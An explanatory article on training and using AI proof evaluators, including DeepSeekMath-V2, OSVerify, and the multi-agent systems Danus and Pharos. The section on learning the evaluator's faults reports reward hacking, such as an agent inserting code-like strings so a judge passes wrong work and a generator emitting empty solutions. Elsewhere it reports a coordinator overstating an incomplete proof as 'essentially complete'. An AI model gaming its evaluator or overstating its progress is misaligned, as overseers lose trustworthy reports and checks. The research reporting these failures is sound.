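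If each of the 12 rounds of review had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of missing it every time would be about one in 4,000. Either the error was very hard to notice in a general review or the reviewers shared a blind spot, as the panels of judges did in Kohli's study. In either case, a reviewer that examines the proof in small parts and follows up each suspicion is more likely to find the error than one doing a thirteenth general review.

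These cases are weaker evidence than the controlled tests. OSVerify always went last, so the comparison includes only errors that the others had missed, and none that they caught and OSVerify would have missed. Liu also helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin constant paper. A list of confirmed errors doesn't show how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss to find them.

OSVerify has also served as the evaluator inside a loop, replacing the usual referee in Rethlas. With this setup, Rethlas produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a programme that links several areas of number theory and geometry. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and human experts then confirmed them. The same combination reproduced the proof of the Manin constant conjecture without human guidance, with OSVerify rejecting the approaches that did not work.

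## Training a model to be the evaluator

Developers usually turn a general model into an evaluator by writing a prompt for it. OSVerify instead uses a model trained to be its validator. Training changes the model's parameters, so it can alter which errors the evaluator finds and how strict it is. It also needs many labelled examples and a lot of computation, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how far prompting falls short.

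### Too lenient, too strict, or right for the wrong reason

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models judge 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts had already marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. The table shows four of the models.

| Evaluator | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
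|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |

Claude Opus accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them but also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it mistook a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation for an error.

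The last column counts a rejection only if the evaluator's explanation matches the experts' analysis. This lowers the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across the 11 models. A wrong explanation does no harm when the evaluator is only a filter, but in a revision loop the generator would try to fix a fault that isn't there and leave the real one in place.

A prompt can change how strict an evaluator is. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one model several prompts for judging proofs. With a general prompt, it accepted almost every valid proof, but only 18 per cent of the proofs it accepted were valid. With a prompt from an Olympiad agent, that figure rose to 58 per cent, and the model accepted 87 per cent of the valid proofs. Training on about 3,000 human-graded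 proofs made the choice of prompt matter much less.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the criticism as well as the score

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model both to write proofs and to judge them. Earlier mathematical models had learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. The team therefore needed an evaluator that could judge a proof without a reference solution.

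They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The evaluator learned from these scores by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the experts gave a proof the score *s* and the evaluator gave it *s′*, the reward was

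1 − |*s′* − *s*|

This formula rewards only the score, so the evaluator could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the faults. Such feedback would give a generator nothing useful to work on.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluator, called a meta-verifier, to judge the first one's reports. Mathematicians graded reports on whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. They then multiplied the first evaluator's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a report with a correct score but invented faults could earn nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier both measured this quality and helped set the reward, so part of the rise may reflect the evaluator adapting to it.

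### How the generator and evaluator improve in turn

The generator's reward comes from the evaluator's score for its proof. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even if the evaluator could easily find a flaw, so they made the self-assessment part of the reward. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. The self-assessment earns reward only if its score agrees with the evaluator's and the meta-verifier confirms the faults it lists. If the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks, the rewards are as follows:

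| Evaluator's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof scores higher when it comes with an accurate list of its faults than when it comes with a claim that it is correct. The generator does best by finding and fixing as many faults as it can before finishing, so it performs part of the generator-evaluator loop itself.

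As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the evaluator needs new examples to keep up. In each iteration, the team trained the evaluator first, used it as the starting point for the generator, and then combined both skills in one model, which became the next evaluator. For the last two iterations, no human labelled the new proofs. The evaluator examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no examination found a real fault, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

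Like OSVerify, this procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But if every examination misses the error in a wrong proof, the proof gets a perfect label and the next evaluator learns to accept errors of that kind. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

Labels from a proof checker would avoid this problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. On four of five benchmarks, evaluators trained on these labels beat evaluators trained on an established set of human labels. Once trained, the evaluator reads ordinary prose and doesn't need Lean. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because the two sets contain different kinds of mathematical text. The wrong proofs came from Claude's mistakes, which may cover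 only a narrow range of errors.

### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and examines each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 examinations before the first revision. It then uses the examination reports to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 examinations. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 examinations, and it usually identified the real faults in its other proofs.

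These scores reflect both the training and the heavy search. Huang and Yang's pipeline had also solved five of the 2025 Olympiad problems with untrained evaluators, so the scores don't show that an evaluator needs training to reach this level.

In July 2026, NVIDIA entered a system based on its Nemotron models in the Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that they largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the reward for self-assessment. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI model to get a perfect score, at the same Olympiad. That result shows how quickly AI performance improved, but not whether a trained evaluator contributed to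 the score.

### The trade between catching errors and refusing valid proofs

Kong and colleagues also trained their own evaluator and used 94 proofs kept out of training to measure the effect of each addition. The last column gives the factor by which passing the check multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Evaluator | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
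| Untrained model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 1.6 |
| Trained with a reward for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 2.0 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 2.4 |
| Plus more expert-graded proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 2.8 |
| Plus repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 3.5 |
| Plus eight checks that must all pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 5.3 |
| *GPT-5.5, for comparison* | 63.2% | 80.0% | 3.2 |

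Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict helped the evaluator catch more errors without rejecting more valid proofs. The team also added expert-graded proofs, choosing difficult cases that were mostly invalid, and the evaluator became more inclined to reject everything. It became a better filter but a worse critic in a loop. With the fix and breakage rates from the earlier example (0.6 and 0.5), the untrained model raises the accuracy of any generator that is right less than 72 per cent of the time. After the extra proofs, that limit falls to 69 per cent.

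Kong and colleagues restored the balance by having models repair about 1,200 of the faulty proofs according to the experts' corrections. Adding the repaired proofs as valid examples raised the limit to 83 per cent. Other models had confirmed the repairs, so errors that those models cannot detect may have entered the training data as valid steps.

Of the valid proofs, 79 per cent passed all eight checks. Only 19 per cent would have passed if the verdicts had been independent, so the evaluator evidently gives nearly the same verdict each time it checks a proof.

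Moshkov and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They compared versions of Nemotron on 300 difficult proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight judgments were favourable. A jury of models from other companies decided which proofs were correct. The general model accepted 31.6 per cent of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8 per cent of the correct ones. The version fine-tuned on examples of writing and checking proofs accepted only 4.5 per cent of the wrong proofs but rejected 69.1 per cent of the correct ones. For the Olympiad, the team combined this version with another trained model and required 16 favourable judgments. The combination accepted 1.1 per cent of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3 per cent of the correct ones.

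A simple revising loop would not work with such a high false rejection rate. This system keeps rejected proofs in a pool with their scores, and the harness can still revise them or submit one at the end. False rejections therefore mainly slow the search, while a false acceptance ends it with a wrong proof.

An evaluator can score better on graded proofs without following the mathematics more closely. Mahdavi and colleagues had their trained evaluators judge solutions, half of them correct, to problems with known numerical answers. Among the solutions the evaluators accepted, the share with the right answer rose by only about two percentage points after training, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the evaluators had learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications.

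Their test of a public set of graded proofs shows how easily this can happen. A rule that rejected every problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted the rest only if the text contained a row of three hyphens, was right 65 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

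### Learning from a reference solution

Expert grades are expensive. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (May 2026), Wu and Raghunathan proposed a way to train an evaluator without them. A model that can't find the error in a solution can often find it when the prompt also contains a correct solution, because it can then compare the two.

Wu and Raghunathan use the same model as both teacher and student. Both receive the problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher receives a reference solution. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. A second reward encourages correct verdicts. The trained evaluator works without a reference solution.

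Having the student practise on its own text matters. When Wu and Raghunathan trained it on feedback written by the teacher, the loop didn't improve. Their explanation is that once the student departs from the teacher's wording, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training.

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both generator and evaluator. The "hard" mathematics problems were ones it solved less than a fifth of the time, and the "hardest" were ones it had failed in all 32 attempts. On the hard problems, accuracy after 20 rounds was 20.6 per cent with the untrained evaluator and 27.4 per cent with the trained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5 per cent with no evaluator, 2.1 per cent with the untrained one and 21.0 per cent with the trained one.

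Both the verdicts and the feedback contributed. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the correct one. Compared with only saying that the solution seemed wrong, the untrained evaluator's comments added 5.2 points on the hard problems, and the trained evaluator's comments added another 3.2. Rewarding the evaluator for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. A version of DeepSeek's second evaluator also had little effect, but they used GPT-5.2 in place of the original, so this is weak evidence against DeepSeek's method.

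### First attempts improve without an evaluator

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from correct answers until further training of that kind brought no gain. In each training run, the generator wrote a solution, the evaluator criticised it and the generator revised it over several rounds. The evaluator's parameters stayed frozen, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known correct one.

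Training with this reward improved the generator's first attempts even with no evaluator present. Accuracy rose from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the hard ones, while the same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain. The reward gives the generator no obvious reason to write better first drafts, since it can rely on the feedback to fix them.

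A further comparison, which pools the two sets of problems, suggests that the trained evaluator was not the main cause.

| Training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained evaluator | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. Most of that improvement seems to come from practice at revising, with a reward for a correct final answer. The trained evaluator made a bigger difference after 20 rounds.

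Training also affected whether revising with feedback worked better than best-of-*n* sampling. With an equal number of attempts, revision did better for the original generator and the one trained in the loop, but worse for the generator trained only to get its first attempt right. All of these results come from small models and one round of training in the loop, and training the evaluator requires problems with reference solutions.

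### When the model's own judgments replace correct answers

In that experiment, a wrong comment could mislead the generator but could not make a wrong answer count as right. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed this safeguard in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* to measure its effect.

The researchers used logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. The researchers kept the answers on which its verdicts clearly agreed, then trained the model to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a second method, the model revised rejected answers, and they trained it on the cases where it rejected one version and accepted the next. For comparison, they ran the first method with correct answers in place of the model's judgments. They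 trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Trained on its own judgments, better method | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, because its judgments were too unreliable to learn from. The middle-sized model gained a good deal, and reached 44.8 per cent when Qi and colleagues trained it on easy puzzles before harder ones. That was still below the 53.3 per cent it reached on the same schedule with correct answers.

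The largest model nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent using correct answers. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its result comes from the method with revision and the other from the simpler method without it. The result using correct answers might have been higher if the researchers had added revision.

Training a model on its own judgments also did little to extend the range of problems it could solve. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, which means the model had become more likely to give an answer it could already find. When Qi and colleagues trained the middle model on open-ended mathematics, where plausible but faulty reasoning is harder to detect, its score on MATH-500 rose only from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent.

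### Learning the evaluator's faults

If the evaluator supplies the reward, training favours whatever the evaluator accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this by training generators on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong evaluator. A panel of stronger models, not used for the reward, scored the same answers. The weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 per cent of verdicts, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92 per cent. With the weak evaluator, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong evaluator, the generator was still improving at the end of training.

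An agent can also learn to exploit a specific weakness in its evaluator. In *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated everyday environments, a language-model judge supplied part of the reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complicated code-like strings in its tool calls, which led the judge to pass incorrect work. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

Training both roles together can fail in other ways. *V₁* (2026) describes an evaluator that gave every solution a score near 0.5, which was never badly wrong. The remedy was to reward only scores within 0.2 of the correct score. In another failure, the generator began to produce empty solutions, which earned the evaluator a high reward because they were easy to identify as wrong.

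Freezing the evaluator, as Wu and Raghunathan did, does not by itself prevent exploitation, because the evaluator's weaknesses stay the same. Their protection came from basing the reward on the correct answer. DeepSeek had no such answers for its proofs and relied on retraining the evaluator as the generator's errors changed.

A second set of judges can reveal exploitation only if it does not share the first evaluator's faults. During the 2026 Olympiad, Nemotron's evaluators gave it a total of about 32 points. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later gave it about the same score. The official graders gave it 30, because the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models share. The jury made the same mistake even though it took no part in the search, so the mistake does not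 show that the generator learned to exploit Nemotron's evaluators in particular.

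## Larger teams of agents with an evaluator inside them

Adding more authors to Rethlas, the proof-writing loop with a fresh referee, would not speed it up much, because they would all be editing the same file. Its successor, Danus, gives each author a separate piece of the proof and lets them build on one another's results. The evaluator's verdicts matter more in such a team than in a pair, where each verdict affects only one draft, because agents that never read the draft also rely on the verdict.

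### How Danus divides a proof

*Danus* (Jihao Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three kinds of agent. A coordinator plans the search but does no mathematics. Three to nine workers, each a copy of the author agent from Rethlas, write proofs. A verifier with a fresh context judges each claim. The workers and the verifier ran on GPT-5.5, which was better at mathematics, and the coordinator ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was better at reading long logs.

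A run goes as follows.

1. The coordinator reads the problem and gives each worker a direction. Some workers try to prove the statement while others try to refute it.
2. A worker chooses one small claim, such as a lemma or a counterexample, writes a proof and lists the accepted facts that the proof uses.
3. The verifier checks the proof and can look up the facts it cites. If the verifier rejects the proof, the worker revises it and submits it again.
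4. If the verifier accepts the proof, the harness adds the claim to a shared "fact graph", with links to the facts it depends on.
5. Every one or two hours, the coordinator reads the logs and the graph, asks GPT-5.5 Pro for strategic advice and reassigns the workers.
6. The run ends when the target statement, or its refutation, enters the graph. There is no limit on rounds.

The graph keeps each worker's context small, because a worker loads only the facts it needs for its current claim. Plans, failed attempts and the advice from GPT-5.5 Pro go into a separate shared memory. Workers can read this memory to avoid repeating a failed approach, but nothing in it counts as proved.

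### Roles set by tool permissions

Danus keeps these roles apart with tool permissions instead of instructions. Liu lists the main ones:

| | Coordinator | Worker | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the shared memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit a claim as a fact | No | Yes | No |
| Decide whether a claim is true | No | No | Yes |

The limits on the coordinator matter because it summarises the whole search, and models tend to summarise optimistically. Liu and colleagues found that an argument with one unproved assumption could appear in a progress report as an "essentially complete" proof. If the coordinator could write to the graph, a summary like that could become a premise for every worker.

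The same separation makes unreliable advice usable. GPT-5.5 Pro's suggestions were often wrong, but a wrong suggestion could only waste a worker's time, because any mathematics based on it still had to pass the verifier.

### How one wrong fact spreads

Permissions can't stop the verifier from accepting a wrong claim. If it wrongly accepts A as a fact, a worker may then use A to prove B. The proof of B may be valid given A, so the verifier can accept it without making a second mistake. Every later fact that relies on A or B has the same problem.

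The risk grows with the number of facts a theorem needs. If a share *e* of accepted facts is wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a theorem depending on *n* facts depends on no wrong ones is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest proof in the Danus paper depends on 664 facts, so the chance would be about 51 per cent if one fact in 1,000 were wrong, and about one in 800 if one in 100 were wrong. A theorem can still be true when its proof uses a wrong fact, but a verifier that would be adequate in a pair could be far too weak here.

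Danus repairs such errors by revocation. When someone finds that a fact is wrong, the harness removes it and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and keeps the rest of the graph.

In one project, Danus proved a conjecture about singularities, which are points where a geometric shape is not smooth. The proof relied on a published paper that defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. The verifier missed the error because it treats cited references as correct, and human experts later found the mistake in the finished manuscript. The links between facts did not help anyone find the error, but once it was known, the harness used them to determine what to remove. It revoked 23 facts and kept 687. Danus then found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof.

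### The five-day run

The largest test took place in June 2026. The problem was to extend a geometric construction called the tangent class to all matroids, including those that don't come from a geometric space. Ronnie Cheng had already solved it but delayed posting the solution so that the systems could not find it.

Seven workers ran for about 50 active hours over five days, and the coordinator consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. The final graph contained 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng, Liu and Gao, 2026) reports that 664 of these facts support the final theorem, but Liu later said that 499 were needed. The higher count includes a simpler version of the theorem that the paper also proves in full, which may explain the difference.

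By either count, the proof used no more than about a fifth of the facts. The unused facts included 849 background calculations and small cases, 562 conditional statements that never led into the proof, and 229 alternative proofs of results the team already had.

Rethlas had failed on the same problem in all three of its runs, with no draft passing the verifier. Its logs show that it kept confusing closely related mathematical objects. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organises the agents, since both systems used the same worker and verifier models. But Danus also had seven workers, advice from a stronger model and no limit on rounds, and it ran only once. The comparison shows that the larger system could solve a problem the simple loop had not, but not that the graph was a better use of the same money than many more runs of Rethlas.

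The verifier's accuracy in this run is also hard to assess, because nobody measured how many accepted facts were wrong. The shared memory holds 3,422 verification records. If each is one verdict, the verifier accepted about 92 per cent of submissions, whereas the referee in QED accepted 8 per cent of whole proofs. A high acceptance rate is plausible because small claims are easier to get right. The experts checked the paper, but 629 of the 664 supporting facts never appear in it as named statements.

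In that check, the experts found two problems. Danus had declared the task finished after constructing the class with fractional coefficients, but the problem asked for whole numbers. The prompt had used the same symbol for both versions, and Danus solved the intended one after the experts pointed out the mismatch. The experts also found a lemma with an incomplete justification, although the lemma is true.

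### What Pharos removed for stronger models

Pharos, released in September 2026, is a redesign of Danus for GPT-6 Astra and other stronger models. According to Liu, it drops the outside consultant and splits the work into larger steps. Danus workers spent about ten minutes on each fact, while Pharos workers spend one to two hours on each harder fact. Pharos also lets workers run large numerical experiments within a budget.

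It keeps the fact graph, the workers and the verifier, but replaces the coordinator's periodic summaries with a "route board" that lists each strategy, its current status and what to try next. Each worker receives only the part about its own route. The coordinator has to try every known technique before workers spend time on new ones.

In its main published test, Pharos found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, in just under 20 hours without human help. Three mathematicians had failed to get the same proof from GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface, even after many rounds of guidance. The table compares this run with four by Danus, using the counts in the Danus paper. Each run had seven workers except the first, which had five.

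| Problem | System | Facts accepted | Facts supporting the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers, a sequence from physics | Danus | 100 | 37 |
| A conjecture about three-dimensional foliations | Danus | 784 | 77 |
| Hidden symmetry of singularities | Danus | 687 | About 10 |
| Tangent classes of matroids | Danus | 3,157 | 664 |
| Hartshorne conjecture | Pharos | 273 | 4 |

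With only four supporting facts, compounding errors are barely a problem. Even if one accepted fact in 100 were wrong, the chance that all four were right would be 96 per cent. But each fact now has a longer proof, which may be harder to verify. Pharos had to revoke and re-prove one of its 273 facts.

Liu also thinks the verifier needs more computation when a team produces more claims, because false lemmas can otherwise fill the graph. This was one reason for building OSVerify.

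### Five arrangements under the same limits

Danus and Pharos have only been tested on a few selected problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising a team much more systematically. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The five arrangements were:

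- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a final step joins together without comparing them or taking a vote;
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator divides the task, cross-checks the results and combines them;
- a decentralised team, in which the agents discuss the task as equals until they agree;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and direct messages between workers.

All five arrangements had the same prompts and tools. The researchers capped the total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than a single agent. The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements. Three of the figures for independent agents are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

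| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| Business tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read company filings while another reads news and a third studies operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used up its limited steps on messages.

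Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7 per cent) and business tasks (66.4 per cent). Across all six benchmarks, they averaged 47.7 per cent, compared with 46.6 for a single agent, 46.3 for centralised teams, 45.2 for hybrids and 37.0 for independent agents.

Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, but a centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens as a single agent. They report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, and the two had nearly the same success rate. This makes the ties and losses worse for teams, and extra computation may explain part of the gain on financial tasks.

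The most robust finding was that extra agents helped less when a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimated that they tended to stop helping once a single agent's success rate passed about 45 per cent. This threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralised teams gained on business tasks, where a single agent scored well above it, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored below it. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 tasks each.

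If the pattern holds for newer models, a team that helped in 2025 may no longer help on the same task. Rajasekaran reached a similar conclusion about the evaluator in Anthropic's application builder.

### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team whose coordinator checked the work. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure wrong answers, so they don't show that a checking coordinator prevents most errors.

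The effect on final results was much smaller. Averaged over the six benchmarks, independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and a single agent on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The centralised team's failure rate was 1.01 times the single agent's. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements, such as efficiency, their error-amplification measure had no significant effect on performance by itself.

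The coordinator did reduce some kinds of error. In 8.3 per cent of cases, agents with a coordinator left out information they had already found, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. Contradictions also became less common. But working in teams introduced coordination failures, such as misreading a message or duplicating a task, which occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases with a coordinator and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid.

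This study can't isolate the value of checking, because the coordinator also divided the task and combined the results, while nothing chose among the independent agents' outputs. A fairer test would keep the coordinator and remove only its checks.

### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read logs from seven popular multi-agent systems to find the causes of failure. Human experts used 150 logs to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and they agreed closely when they classified the same logs (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). A language model then helped label a collection of more than 1,600 logs.

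The 14 kinds fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares from an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 logs.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Unclear instructions or badly defined roles | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information or failing to ask for clarification | 36.9% |
| Checking | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or approving a wrong result | 21.3% |

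The shares describe where the researchers saw something go wrong, not how many failures a given repair would remove. A better evaluator might prevent more than 21 per cent of failures, because an evaluator at the end could also catch a wrong result that began with unclear instructions. It might not prevent all of them, since a generator with unclear instructions may be unable to fix what the evaluator rejects.

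The systems in the study ran on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents running on newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and found similar shares, with 44.2 per cent for system design and 23.5 per cent for checking. It studied a different system doing different work, so it isn't a strict replication, but its results give no sign that better models have made checking failures rare.

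It also found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent had approved something wrong in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. Some difference is inevitable, because a failed run has more wrong output to approve. More surprisingly, an agent can often approve a mistake and still finish the task correctly.

In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, 75 per cent of failures were runs that ended normally with a wrong result. A harness that checks only for crashes and error messages would miss these. Language-model judges disagreed about the causes of failures even when they had the correct answer.

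Finding a fault helps only if the team acts on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that work for different people and have private information, lists "detection without consequence" as a separate kind of failure, in which an agent notices a problem but the team carries on as before. Danus avoids this failure for the claims it checks because a rejected claim cannot enter the graph.

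### What a team loses at handovers

Whenever one agent passes work to another, it has to compress its information into a message or a file. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked in a fixed sequence of stages to estimate the probability of events. In one case, the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident estimate based on very little. In another case, agents criticised one another's estimates, and the majority persuaded a correct minority to change its view.

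Danus lost information when it turned its graph into a paper. The coordinator merged several facts into one step or added a connecting sentence that no verifier had checked, so a manuscript could be wrong even though every fact behind it was right. In one project, the first draft misstated a key lemma that was correct in the graph. Liu and colleagues therefore run the verifier on the finished manuscript too. In that project, the verifier rejected the draft and Danus repaired it without help.

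An evaluator is therefore most useful each time an agent rewrites work handed to it, even if the evaluator has already approved all the parts. These extra checks add to the cost, but an earlier check provides little evidence about text written after it.

### The price of more agents

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team on 48 matched planning tasks, half with GPT-6.1 Sol and half with Claude Opus 5.5. The teams read about twice as many tokens and wrote 23 times as many (about 15 times with Sol and 35 times with Opus). A typical team run took 1.8 times as long with Sol and four times as long with Opus.

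There is some evidence of an efficient team size, but it concerns only token use per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that this was lowest when about eight agents built a web application. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. Tokens per agent also don't measure whether the application worked.

For debates, the cost of the messages can be calculated. Suppose *K* agents each write an answer in each of *T* rounds, and after the first round each reads the others' latest answers. If a share *r* of the tokens in a single attempt belongs to the answer and the rest to the prompt, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate costs as much as this many independent attempts:

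*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the total is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, which is equivalent to writing 20 answers, although the team writes only ten.

Comparisons that account for the extra computation usually favour simpler methods. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single attempt averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, a debate between five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also took less computation than the debate because it needed no discussion.

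Tran and Kiela found a similar result when they compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using equal numbers of reasoning tokens. Some teams debated, some worked in sequence, and some divided the question into parts. On questions that require several facts, the single agent matched or beat the teams in all three model families tested, unless something interfered with its use of its context.

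These results are evidence against the claim that more agents make a system more reliable. They apply less to Danus, because they concern questions with short answers, where every agent can read all the relevant material and a harness can take a vote.

### When a team is worth its cost

A team has a clearer advantage when the work is too long for one context. The 3,157 facts of the matroid run, with their proofs, would have filled a single agent's context many times over. Each worker needed only a few of them, and could use a fact without reading its proof because the verifier had approved it. Besides removing errors, the evaluator makes it reasonable for one agent to rely on another's work.

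Agents can also combine information that none of them has alone. In principle, even pieces of evidence that look worthless separately can be decisive together. For example, if three agents each know the result of one coin toss, together they can tell whether the number of heads is odd, but any one or two of them can only guess. In practice, agents also have to pass on their evidence and use it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence for a four-choice question and let them debate. The debating agents scored higher than a group that did not communicate and cost less to run, but they still scored below random guessing.

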